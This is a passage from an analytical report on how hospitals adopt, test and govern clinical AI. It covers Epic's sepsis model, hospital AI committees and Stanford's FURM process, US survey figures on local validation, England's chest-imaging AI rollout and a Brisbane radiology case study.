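Epic's tools have a modest record overall. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients, TechTarget reports. The average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for a model of unplanned readmission and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an emergency transfer to intensive care. Epic responded that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models and that the new sepsis model had since passed an independent test (the one by Wong and colleagues). This is a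 reasonable defense of the new version, but Epic in effect accepted much of the criticism of the old one.

### Did switching it on help patients?

Wong and colleagues did not study deaths or other outcomes, so the second version's better accuracy is not yet evidence of better care. An accurate model may do no good if staff ignore it, and even one that ranks patients poorly could help by making them think about sepsis.

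Epic cited its customers' results as evidence for the first version. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a spokesperson credits the model with a 22 percent fall in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health in South Carolina and a 7 percent fall at Yale. Healthcare Innovation gives the Prisma figure as 4 percent. Both figures could be right if mortality fell by 4 percentage points from about 18 percent. Hospitals that install a sepsis alert usually push staff to treat sepsis faster in other ways at the same time, so any of these changes could have caused the drop in deaths.

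Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when their hospital used the model. But in a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, patients received antibiotics sooner when a sepsis warning went to the treating staff and a pharmacist. The pharmacist's involvement may have contributed as much to that result as the score did.

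*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18 percent reduction in mortality at a New Jersey health system that used Epic's Deterioration Index. This is a different score from the Epic Sepsis Model, but the arrangement resembles Duke's because the alerts went straight to a team whose job was to respond. It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the score rather than the team.

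### Why hospitals took it

Epic told Becker's that it does not charge for its sepsis model, and the data the model needed were already in the record. Hospitals therefore had few of the usual occasions to ask for evidence, such as a tender, a contract negotiation or a budget request. The model did not need a regulator's review before use either. MedCity News (2026) notes that many sepsis tools have run without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2026 Bayesian Health, which licenses the TREWS technology, became the first company to gain FDA clearance for an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis.

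The model cost little to switch on but more to run well. Some hospitals told STAT that patients had benefited after staff spent at least a year refining it. Hospitals that skipped this refinement saved money but left more work for the nurses and doctors who answered the alerts.

Epic also gave hospitals up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades, through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic has said that the programme is voluntary and that the sepsis prediction model it requires can come from any source, including the hospital itself. This is true, but for most hospitals the free model already in the record would have been the obvious way to qualify. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, said that Epic boasts of adoption rates while "essentially paying for adoptions".

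Hospitals also faced pressure from elsewhere to act on sepsis. Federal agencies judge them on their sepsis care, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes the main international guidelines, strongly recommends screening hospital patients. These pressures are close to the ones DiMaggio and Powell call coercive and normative. An alert lets a hospital show that it screens, whether or not the alert identifies patients earlier. Singh doubted that the first version of the Epic model would even improve a hospital's quality figures.

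It is harder to prove that hospitals imitated each other. More than half of the US health systems in one survey used electronic alerts, and nearly all of those had one for sepsis, so a hospital without one would have stood out. Hospitals may also have taken the model's use in hundreds of other hospitals as evidence that somebody had checked it. But the same pattern would appear if each hospital had accepted a free feature from its vendor without considering what other hospitals did, and that explanation needs fewer assumptions.

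The limits on disclosure made it harder for hospitals to learn when others had found the model useless and turned it off. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the model's first version sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals shut them down.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of the model, while 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second. Switching means training the new model on local records and choosing a new threshold, which takes staff time that the first version did not require.

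## Hospital committees that approve AI

Michigan's test of the Epic model came from the chair of a new hospital committee on machine learning. By 2024 such committees were common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 percent of US hospitals with predictive AI (models that classify people or give them a risk score) named a dedicated committee or task force among those accountable for evaluating it. The figure comes from a questionnaire and doesn't distinguish committees that test every tool on local records from those that only read the vendor's marketing material.

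### Who sits on the committees and what they can refuse

For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people about AI in radiology, half in the US and half in the UK, between March 2024 and March 2025. The abstract describes them all as practitioners with governance experience, but the paper lists six with no governance role and three from industry or a regulator. Ten had worked on governance inside their own hospital. All but one of the Americans in clinical posts worked at academic medical centres, so the US hospitals in the study are mostly well-equipped.

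Even so, the 15 institutions had little in common. One American physicist, whose hospital was still writing its AI policy, called AI "the Wild West in medicine".

One US committee had physicians, imaging scientists, nurses, IT staff and an ethicist. Another brought together people from clinical work, quality assurance, information security and software development. A British hospital had patients on its main panel and on a separate one. An American physicist was thinking of adding a section chief and experts in ethics and regulation, but worried that such a large group would get little done.

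Most of these committees began with a few motivated employees, often working unpaid. Many were medical physicists or clinical scientists, who check that scanners work properly. Some of them felt their hospitals had overlooked them when buying AI. To test tools, some hospitals relied on medical students and residents who would soon move on.

The committees also had very different powers. A member of one American committee said it rarely rejected proposals but sent them back for better documentation or justification, partly out of concern that people would go around a committee that refused too often. The same person thought committees elsewhere acted more like a "toll booth", and several American centres did make a tool pass a series of thresholds before anyone could use it. A British clinical scientist described a gateway that dealt mainly with commercial products, which would leave the hospital's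 own software with less scrutiny.

Some hospitals ran new tools in "shadow mode", collecting results in the background, as Duke did in its silent period. Several interviewees said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trials. In Britain, procurement rules also made trials difficult. One radiologist explained that buyers score the evidence a vendor submits and have no real way to try the product on their own patients' data.

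Committees had the least control over a tool after its launch. A British interviewee said that getting a tool approved took so much work that checking it later became an afterthought. An American radiologist described practices realising that they had five tools and were not really tracking the quality of any. Another radiologist, outside the academic centres, trusted vendors to report how their products performed because the hospital lacked the resources to check.

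Nearly everyone agreed that the clinician who uses a tool bears final responsibility for the patient, but they did not agree on who should check that the tool still works. Ganesh and colleagues see a risk of what Elish, the anthropologist from Duke's project, calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

### Committees and regulators

Clinicians do not always know that a product approved by a regulator can still be wrong for their hospital. One radiologist, who had already put some AI tools into use, thought that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, also meant that it worked on a particular hospital's patients. A British clinical scientist had to explain that it did not.

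Other interviewees complained of too much outside guidance. Government agencies, professional colleges and the health service in England had all issued guidance on AI, with overlapping aims. Interviewees wanted one clear set of instructions, but they also wanted each hospital to adapt its checks to its own patients, which a single national rulebook would make harder.

Interviewees listed the lack of explainability among their worries, along with bias, overreliance and performance that drifts over time. But Ganesh and colleagues describe no committee that refused a tool because it could not explain its outputs. The committee requests they report were for documentation, a justification for buying the tool, or evidence that it worked.

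### How Stanford assesses a proposed tool

Stanford Health Care has published one of the more detailed processes for assessing AI, called FURM (fair, useful and reliable models). The steps below come from accounts by Stanford staff, chiefly *Creating Fair, Useful, Reliable and Models in Healthcare*, a set of slides by Shah, the health system's chief data scientist.

1. A request arrives, either as a problem that somebody wants to solve or as a product that somebody wants to use. Both go through the same process, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*.
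2. The team writes a statement of the need and defines the use case. Becker’s Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* describes purpose and goals as the first of three stages.
3. The team reviews ethical concerns.
4. It draws up a business case, with financial projections to show whether the hospital could keep paying for the tool.
5. It estimates by simulation how useful the tool would be, and how much work it would create for staff.
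6. The model itself comes only after all this on Shah's list.
7. After launch, Stanford monitors whether the system holds up technically and how well it performs.

The fifth step is the least familiar, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Take again the invented alert that flagged 114 of 1,000 patients, 16 of them correctly. Suppose that the nurses have time to check only 57 flagged patients, and that they choose them at random. The number of sick patients they can expect to find is

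$$\text{found} = \text{correct alerts} \times \frac{\text{alerts checked}}{\text{alerts raised}} = 16 \times \frac{57}{114} = 8$$

If a better model caught 18 of the 20 sick patients with the same 98 false alarms, the nurses would find 18 × 57/116, or just under 9. With time to check every alert from the old model, they would find 16. Checking the highest scores first would help too, but the hospital in this example gains far more from extra nursing time than from a more accurate model. Shah also says in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* that the benefit of a model depends on the workflow around it and on whether staff have time to act.

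Stanford's FURM process does not require a tool to explain its individual outputs. Someone can raise the issue during the ethics review, but none of the published steps depends on it. The process more closely resembles model documentation, except that Stanford's team writes much of it, and much of it concerns the hospital. A vendor can supply accuracy figures for its model, but it cannot know how many nurses will be free on a given night.

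By the time the team published its first six assessments, two of the six tools had moved on to planning and implementation. The assessments do filter tools, but six tools are too few to show whether the right ones advanced. The team has released its methods and software for other hospitals, which would still need people who can run the simulations.

### When one doctor carries the project

Many hospitals have no data science team comparable to Stanford's. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 55 people at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland between November 2023 and April 2024. The interviewees included clinicians, managers, lawyers, IT staff and company representatives. The study is part of CAIDX, a European project that helps hospitals adopt diagnostic AI.

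Often a single motivated physician drove the purchase of an AI tool but lacked the time, technical knowledge and understanding of hospital procedure needed to see it through. Departments had no employee whose job was to introduce new technology. Progress depended on favours, especially from the IT department, and one German radiologist thought doctors were lucky if they found a colleague there who liked such projects. Junior doctors on temporary contracts left and took what they had learned with them. Introducing a tool often took many months and sometimes more than a year.

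The professions involved also used different terms and assumptions, and they seldom met face to face for long. Clinicians wanted a stable tool that fitted their routine, while IT staff and vendors were used to constant updates. One interviewee, a computer scientist, thought the most important thing was "trying to find the same language". Hospitals made this harder by leaving clinicians out of early meetings to save their time, and then acquired products that did not suit the work.

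Several people could each assume that someone else had checked the tool. One radiologist had no time to look into the matter and assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked by someone" responsible for it. Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap because they think current certification suits AI poorly and leaves much of the quality control to users.

Most clinicians in the study did not want to learn how a model works and expected a certified product to be reliable, but they wanted a way to look further when a result seemed doubtful. One urologist suggested a "More Information" button. The researchers used the interviews to draw up eight questions that vendors should answer. Seven can be answered in documentation, on topics such as the tool's purpose, training data, accuracy and limits. Only one, about which features or image areas led to a particular prediction,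 requires explaining an output.

The formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, so the complaints may fit German hospitals best. The other sites then compared the results with their own notes. The Danish and Swedish sites had already set up central innovation offices to handle the contracts and paperwork, and the researchers recommend that others do the same. They also acknowledge that their participants, found mostly through professional contacts, may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most hospital staff.

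### How many US hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of these, 69 percent used predictive AI and 77 percent used generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes. Their paper does not cover testing. The latest figures on testing come from Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 survey, which counted only hospitals that used predictive models.

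| Survey year | Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested most or all models locally for accuracy | Tested at least a few for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Tested at least a few for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 69% (57% within the EHR) | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 71% (within the EHR) | 71% | 82% | 57% | 74% |
| 2023 | 66% (within the EHR) | 63% | 80% | 44% | 73% |

The apparent fall in use between 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence that hospitals are giving up predictive models. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. The 2025 questionnaire also had a separate question about tools outside the record software, where some hospitals may have listed tools they would previously have counted as part of the record.

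The gap between the columns also explains a statistic repeated in newspapers and trade journals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), a summary of research on the 2023 survey, reports that fewer than half of the hospitals using such tools had evaluated them for bias. Healthcare Dive gives the figures as 44 percent for bias and 61 percent for accuracy, close to the shares of hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Almost three quarters of hospitals had tested at least one model for bias that year.

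Neither count measures how good the tests were. More worrying, 15 percent of hospitals in 2024 did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had tested for bias, even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. Hardly any hospitals reported doing no testing, so most of those outside the 82 and 74 percent did not know.

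Three quarters of the hospitals also named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and more than half named at least three. Several checks may be safer than one, but they may also lead each body to believe that another has done the work, as the German radiologist described.

### Large, rich and connected hospitals

Large hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems are well ahead of the rest.

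| Share using predictive AI within the EHR | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 53% | 59% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 80% |
| 400 beds or more | 90% | 96% |
| Independent hospital | 31% | 37% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Critical access hospital (very small and remote) | 46% | 50% |
| Market-leading EHR vendor | 87% | 90% |
| Any other vendor | 48% | 50% |

These categories overlap, since a large hospital is also likely to belong to a system and to use Epic. Richwine and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic in the 2025 data while holding the others equal. Hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and those with Epic were 21 points more likely than those with another vendor. Large hospitals were 14 points more likely than small ones, and the fifth of hospitals with the highest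 operating margins were 13 points more likely than the rest.

Chang and colleagues found that medium and large hospitals, those in cities and those in systems were more likely to evaluate their AI models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2023 the same was true of hospitals with high operating margins. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, gives several possible reasons, suggested in the study behind the 2023 figures, why a hospital might skip testing. Testing costs money and needs technical staff, hospitals are not paid to do it, and managers may underestimate the danger or think that no one requires it.

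### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, tried to give them a common standard. It wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that works with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

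A hospital that followed the guidance would put somebody with technical expertise in charge and keep its board informed, but it would not need a separate AI committee. Before buying a tool, it would ask the vendor how the tool had been tested and evaluated for bias, and whether the vendor would tune or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. The guidance recommends collecting these facts on a model card, which is similar to Duke's Model Facts sheet. The hospital would then check tools that affect clinical decisions more often than other tools.

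In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI mostly ask for model documentation and local validation. They mention the "black box" problem as a risk in the introduction, but none of the seven elements requires a tool to give reasons for an output. They use "transparency" to mean that patients and staff should know when and how the hospital uses AI.

CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission used them to develop a voluntary certification, launched the same year. The certification covers an organization's governance, data management, handling of bias, monitoring and training. It does not validate any product (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*). A certified hospital could therefore still use a poor sepsis model, although its monitoring should detect the problem.

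Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, became the first organization to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification in the summer of 2026. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the system says that every tool is traced much as in an ordinary hospital inspection. Healthcare Dive reports that certification took three weeks, but the system had already used its own governance framework for four years. Organizations pay a fee based on their type and size. The system's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) tells patients that they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care, which again concerns the use of a tool rather than the reasons for its outputs.

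### Do committees make AI safer?

None of these surveys or interview studies measured whether patients fare better in hospitals with an AI committee. The Michigan case is still the best argument for committees. A committee that only collected documents would have had no reason to object to Epic's model, whose weakness came out only when Singh's team ran it on the hospital's own records. A regulator could not have run that test for every hospital. So a committee probably makes AI safer if it can test a tool and stop its use, as Duke's could. A committee that can do neither may do some harm by leading doctors to believe that somebody has checked the tool.

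The complaint that committees cause delay is partly fair. Hospitals in the CAIDX study could take over a year to introduce a tool, but interviewees blamed incompatible computers, data protection and unclear responsibilities more than committee caution. A good committee with a known procedure might well have sped up the process.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) offers some evidence on speed from the 2024 survey. Among hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch, 40 percent already had generative AI in their record software and another 40 percent planned to have it within a year. Among those that did only one of the three, 61 percent already had it and 18 percent were planning it. The more thorough hospitals do look slower, but those that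 did none of the three were further behind than either group, with 28 percent using it.

Data from a single point in time cannot establish that the testing caused the wait. A few large chains could account for some of it, since 51 percent of for-profit hospitals planned to start within a year and under 7 percent had started. The wait seems to have been short. In 2024, 56 percent of all hospitals had generative AI in their record software or planned to add it within a year, and in 2025, 61 percent had it.

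The objection about rich hospitals is the hardest to answer. Local testing takes data scientists and clean records, and a hospital with 25 beds may have neither. Small hospitals are still adopting generative AI at nearly the same rate as similar hospitals, so their patients may face the risks of untested tools. In 2025, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

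Some of the radiology staff whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed wanted shared testing of AI tools, through the health service in England or an independent body. One American said there was no equivalent of *Consumer Reports*, the magazine that tests household products. Shared testing would let a small hospital look up how a tool had performed at similar hospitals. Interviewees in both countries said that liability and reputation were obstacles, because a hospital that publishes a tool's failures also reveals its own.

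## Chest imaging AI in English hospitals and in Brisbane

In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England tried to spare hospitals some of the work of choosing AI by having them buy it in groups. That June, NHS England, which leads the service nationally, announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. According to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*, the country's hospitals take more than 600,000 chest X-rays a month.

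The fund supported 12 imaging networks, regional groups of hospitals that coordinate their scanning. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organizations that run its general hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is an independent evaluation, led from University College London, of how the networks bought and installed the tools. Between March and September 2024, the team held 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other sessions, and read 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. One of the other two was having serious trouble with its rollout, so the interviews probably miss some of the worst problems.

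### Planned and actual dates

NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools a month later. The evaluation gives dates for the three networks it studied in depth.

| | Plan | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Tools in clinical use | From December 2023 | September to December 2024 | July to December 2024 | January 2025 |

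Contracts therefore came four to ten months late, a delay that Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) highlighted. The plan allowed one month between signing and first use, but the three networks took about six, two and four months to get their first site working.

By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools on patients. By June 2025, 43 were, which left 23 trusts (35 percent) without them a year and a half after the planned start. Some of the delay came from an optimistic plan, which gave hospitals about five months from the announcement to sign contracts for a kind of product that many of them had never bought.

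### Why it took so long

Each network set up a panel of radiologists, radiographers (who take X-rays, and some of whom also report on them), IT specialists and others to choose a product. Each panel received four to nine bids, with so much technical paperwork that members feared missing something important. Some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this phase, quotes a radiologist who thought the products all did much the same thing: "It's going to be extremely difficult to pick which one's best". Panel members thought it would have helped to see the software running on their own hospital's systems.

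Sixteen suppliers bid, and two of them won all the contracts that nine of the ten networks had awarded. The losing companies asked for feedback, disputed the results and sometimes brought legal challenges, and one radiologist described this as the longest part of the process. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some networks appointed a lead trust to sign for the others, and in other networks each trust completed its own contract.

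Then the software had to work with two older systems, one that stores the images and one that manages radiology appointments and reports. Trusts in the same network often had these from different vendors, so engineers had to connect the software separately at each trust. One network had already bought a single image store for all its hospitals. Its lead radiologist repeated a colleague's remark that such projects were usually like skateboarding on gravel, but this one was like skateboarding on concrete. Another network took the fund as a chance to move its trusts onto a common system, which delayed its AI but may make the next purchase easier.

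Trusts also ran their own safety and data protection approvals, and many would not accept a form that another trust had filled in. Some approval committees met so rarely that finished applications had to wait. The staff doing this work were also coping with winter illness and, in some places, doctors' strikes. The work went noticeably better in trusts that had a dedicated project manager than in those where radiologists and other staff did it on top of their usual jobs.

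IT integration is not always this hard. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) studied a chest X-ray tool at five English sites in a separate project. The IT staff there found it no worse than other software. One explained that the hospital's system only had to store a one or a zero for each X-ray and show it in a column. The difficulty seems to depend on how much a hospital wants to do with the output and how many systems that output must reach.

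### What the buyers scored

All ten networks in the evaluation scored bids on quality, for 40 to 80 percent of the marks, and on price, for 20 to 50 percent. Six also scored social value, five cultural fit and one sustainability, each worth 10 percent. Most networks chose the bid with the best quality score even though it did less well on price.

Explanation was not a separate criterion. Panels may have asked about it under "quality", which Ramsay and colleagues do not break down, but it can't have been a leading concern when even cultural fit had its own criterion. The requirements for the national list, from which networks had to choose their suppliers, also concerned other matters: cybersecurity, compliance with medical device rules, the capacity to install the product at several sites, and cost. Panels everywhere had to consider equality between patient groups, but this rarely changed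 a decision, and some interviewees called it "box-ticking". A required question about explanations might have had as little effect.

The hospitals still received something like an explanation. In the training sessions that the researchers watched, suppliers showed staff how the software highlighted areas of interest on a scan and displayed a bar for its confidence. The highlighting resembles a saliency map, though the evaluation does not describe how the tools produced it. Neither the highlighting nor the bar gives a reason for the software's finding.

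Trainers stressed that staff had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and that the human reading took precedence. But in eight of the ten networks, the software also sorted scans by urgency. A radiologist who finds an X-ray at the top of the list already has a fair idea of the AI's result, so the first reading is less independent than the rule suggests. Explanations are also less necessary when the software is used to sort the queue, because a person will still read every X-ray.

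### Daily use and the lung cancer trial

The first phase of the evaluation ended before most trusts had started using the tools, so it provided little evidence about daily use. The protocol for a second phase, *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), planned detailed studies of three trusts and lighter ones of up to nine more. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), in which three of the researchers discuss the results, reports that staff liked the tools more than the researchers had expected and valued them as a second check. Where the team could measure it, the AI had moved about 90 percent of images highly suspicious for cancer up the queue.

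The effects on patients were much less clear. After introducing the AI, some trusts followed up more people and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. The tools appeared to save money overall, but the gain in patients' health was negligible and the records of installation costs were incomplete. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor whether the software was helping. One had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, a risk that explainable AI would not have reduced.

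Individual hospitals report better results. *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* (Phillips) quotes staff at one trust who call the outcome "phenomenal" after a year and credit the software with shorter waits. Some of the staff praising it ran the rollout, and the article appeared in a radiographers' professional magazine, so it is evidence of staff enthusiasm more than of the software's effect.

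LungIMPACT, a randomized trial of the tool that Stavropoulou and colleagues studied, provides a stronger test. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five trusts. On some days the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and on others it left the queue unchanged. Staff could see the AI's marks on both kinds of day, so the trial measured only the effect of the reordering. The typical wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from UCLH BRC, the London hospital research centre that supported the trial. Among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

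This is unsurprising, because thirteen hours is about 1 percent of 46 days. Even if a hospital had passed on the whole saving, its patients would have been diagnosed only about half a day sooner. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said the delay came afterwards, in telling the patient and arranging a CT scan, a clinic visit and a meeting of specialists.

The trial also found 53 patients with cancer whose X-rays the AI had flagged as abnormal but the radiologist had not. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had judged abnormal. A persuasive explanation might have mattered most for these 53 patients. But the published summary does not show whether the radiologists saw the AI's mark and rejected it, or whether the mark was in the right place, so it is unclear how much an explanation would have helped.

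National policy moved ahead of this evidence. Stavropoulou and colleagues report that in 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on value for money, judged the evidence on chest X-ray software too weak for routine use. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* adds that NICE wanted developers to run prospective studies. NICE still allowed the software to be used in research or with special funding, and a one-off national fund arguably counts as special funding.

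In June 2026, about three months after the trial appeared, the UK government promised £20 million to take the tools to every trust in England by 2029. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* claims that the tools have already given more than 4 million people a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear. The trial supports the claim of a faster all-clear, since reports did come sooner, but not the claim of a faster diagnosis. The announcement also compares an average of four days to analyse scans with eight days "for the most complex cases previously", and it is unclear whether the two figures describe the same kind of case. Even if they do, the AI may not account for the whole difference, because some hospitals reorganized their reporting at the same time, and Ramsay and colleagues found that such changes were already shortening waits before the AI was switched on.

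### A chest CT tool in Brisbane

A large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, installed its chest AI without support from a national programme. The commercial tool, which the Australian regulator had approved, used several neural networks to mark possible problems on CT scans. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and liked it.

Naicker and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, interviewed staff in the year before the launch, during an eight-week rollout and in the year after it. They held 43 interviews: 20 with registrars (doctors training as radiologists), 16 with consultants and seven with radiographers. Only nine people took part at more than one stage, so comparisons over time are mostly between different people. The researchers used the NASSS framework, as the English evaluators did, to sort everything that interviewees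 described as a barrier or a help.

| | Before | During rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers, total | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| – organizational | 26 | 14 | 18 |
| – technical | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| – staff's own doubts, such as trust and liability | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Enablers, total | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

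The last two rows divide the totals by the number of interviews. The total number of barriers rose by half after the rollout, but there were twice as many interviews, so the number per interview fell. The counts are no more than the "descriptive aid" that Naicker and colleagues call them. A remark that the AI's images appeared in an odd order counts as much as a remark that false marks had made a consultant give up on the tool. The interviewers also adapted their questions to each person, which affects what came up.

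The shift from organizational to technical barriers also needs careful interpretation. Before the launch, nobody in the department had used the tool in routine work, so staff could not yet complain about its false marks. They talked instead about how the hospital had handled earlier software, and they expected little planning and weak support.

Their expectations were right. One registrar remembered a single meeting where staff learned the tool was coming, and a radiographer admitted that most radiographers had not been told. Some clinicians missed the vendor's demonstration, which took place partway through the rollout. Because doctors rotated through the department, many started using the software with no introduction and worked it out for themselves.

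The technical complaints included the tool marking harmless spots and image artefacts, and one consultant described it circling faeces in the bowel. Its extra images came in a different order from one scanner to the next, and were sometimes late or missing. One consultant held finished reports back for hours before signing, in case new AI results arrived after sign-off.

### How the tool became an optional second check

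Before the launch, some radiologists hoped the AI would speed up reporting, and one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent" not to look at it. A year later, nobody seems to have organized their work around it. Those who still used it read the scan themselves before opening the AI's result.

One consultant looked for nodules and then checked whether the software had found the same ones. Another used it as a checklist for complicated scans with many findings. A third used the marks to spot that something was there, then went back to the plain images to identify it because the marks covered details. A fourth had usually written the report before looking at the output and seldom changed it. Others ignored the output because checking "each little dot" slowed them down.

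Reading the image before checking the tool's output kept the radiologist in charge of the diagnosis and limited the harm from the tool's mistakes. A false mark required only a second look, and if the tool missed a nodule, the radiologist was no less likely to find it than when working alone. But reading first also meant the tool could save hardly any time. This use accounts for most of the increase in technical enablers, from four during the rollout to 22 afterwards, so in the study it is both a success and a sign of how far expectations had fallen. The consultant who seldom changed a report was indifferent to the tool if it was free and saw no value in it if it was expensive.

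The department also needed less help than when it chose the tool, because staffing improved and the backlog of scans shrank during the study. Stavropoulou and colleagues found a similar situation at an English site that already offered same-day CT scans, where staff thought the AI would make little difference.

Staff in the English trusts were instructed to read each image before looking at the AI's result, and Brisbane's radiologists came to do the same through experience. Lung radiologists at the US hospital also read first, and they came to depend on their tool. Reading first is evidently compatible with both heavy use of an AI and almost none.

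### Clutter and requests for explanation

Radiologists in Brisbane complained that the tool produced too much output. A registrar said it "spits out so many images and random tables" and doubted that many people looked at them. One consultant wanted a traffic-light system instead, and another said the department needed to cut the number of image series.

The extra images were more than an annoyance because doctors felt responsible for them. One consultant described the mentality in radiology as "if it's on a screen, you have to comment on it", so every additional picture was one more thing to review and perhaps to answer for. Another consultant refused to mention every dot because the report would run to ten pages and nobody would read it. In England, Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to accept the AI's marks even when they suspected a false alarm, because they were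 accountable for what they left out.

This is a problem for explainable AI because most explanations add output, such as another image series for a heatmap or another table for a list of influential features. The Brisbane tool gave no reasons, so the study didn't test how radiologists would respond to them. But a department that already found the circles and tables excessive would probably have welcomed reasons only if they replaced something or helped it dismiss false marks faster.

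Staff mostly asked for practical things. In Brisbane they suggested that the software could put urgent scans first, supply measurements and compare a patient's scans over time, and many wanted proper training. A registrar who got only "pictures with circles" was unsure what the tool was for, which a page of documentation could have explained. In England, staff asked for more practice cases and clearer rules about who was responsible when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. A review of 114 studies that accompanied the English evaluation lists transparency among the things that help, but the term there refers to training staff and telling patients how the AI is used.

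The closest thing to a demand for reasons came from a radiologist at one of the trial hospitals, who complained that the tool "is just saying there's a blob there" without considering the patient's age, ethnicity or medical history. Showing how the software had weighed the pixels would not have met that objection, because the software did not have that information. Patients were more troubled by the lack of insight into how the tool worked. Some of those Stavropoulou and colleagues consulted thought of AI as a black box, and one man asked how anyone would know when it had made a mistake.

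Naicker and colleagues conclude that lasting use requires both technical refinement and interpretability, but their interviews support the need for refinement much better than the need for interpretability. None of the staff they quote asked why the software had circled a particular spot, though the quotations are a selection and the researchers did not set out to ask about explanations. Radiologists who can see that the software has circled faeces may not be curious about why it did so.

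## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians

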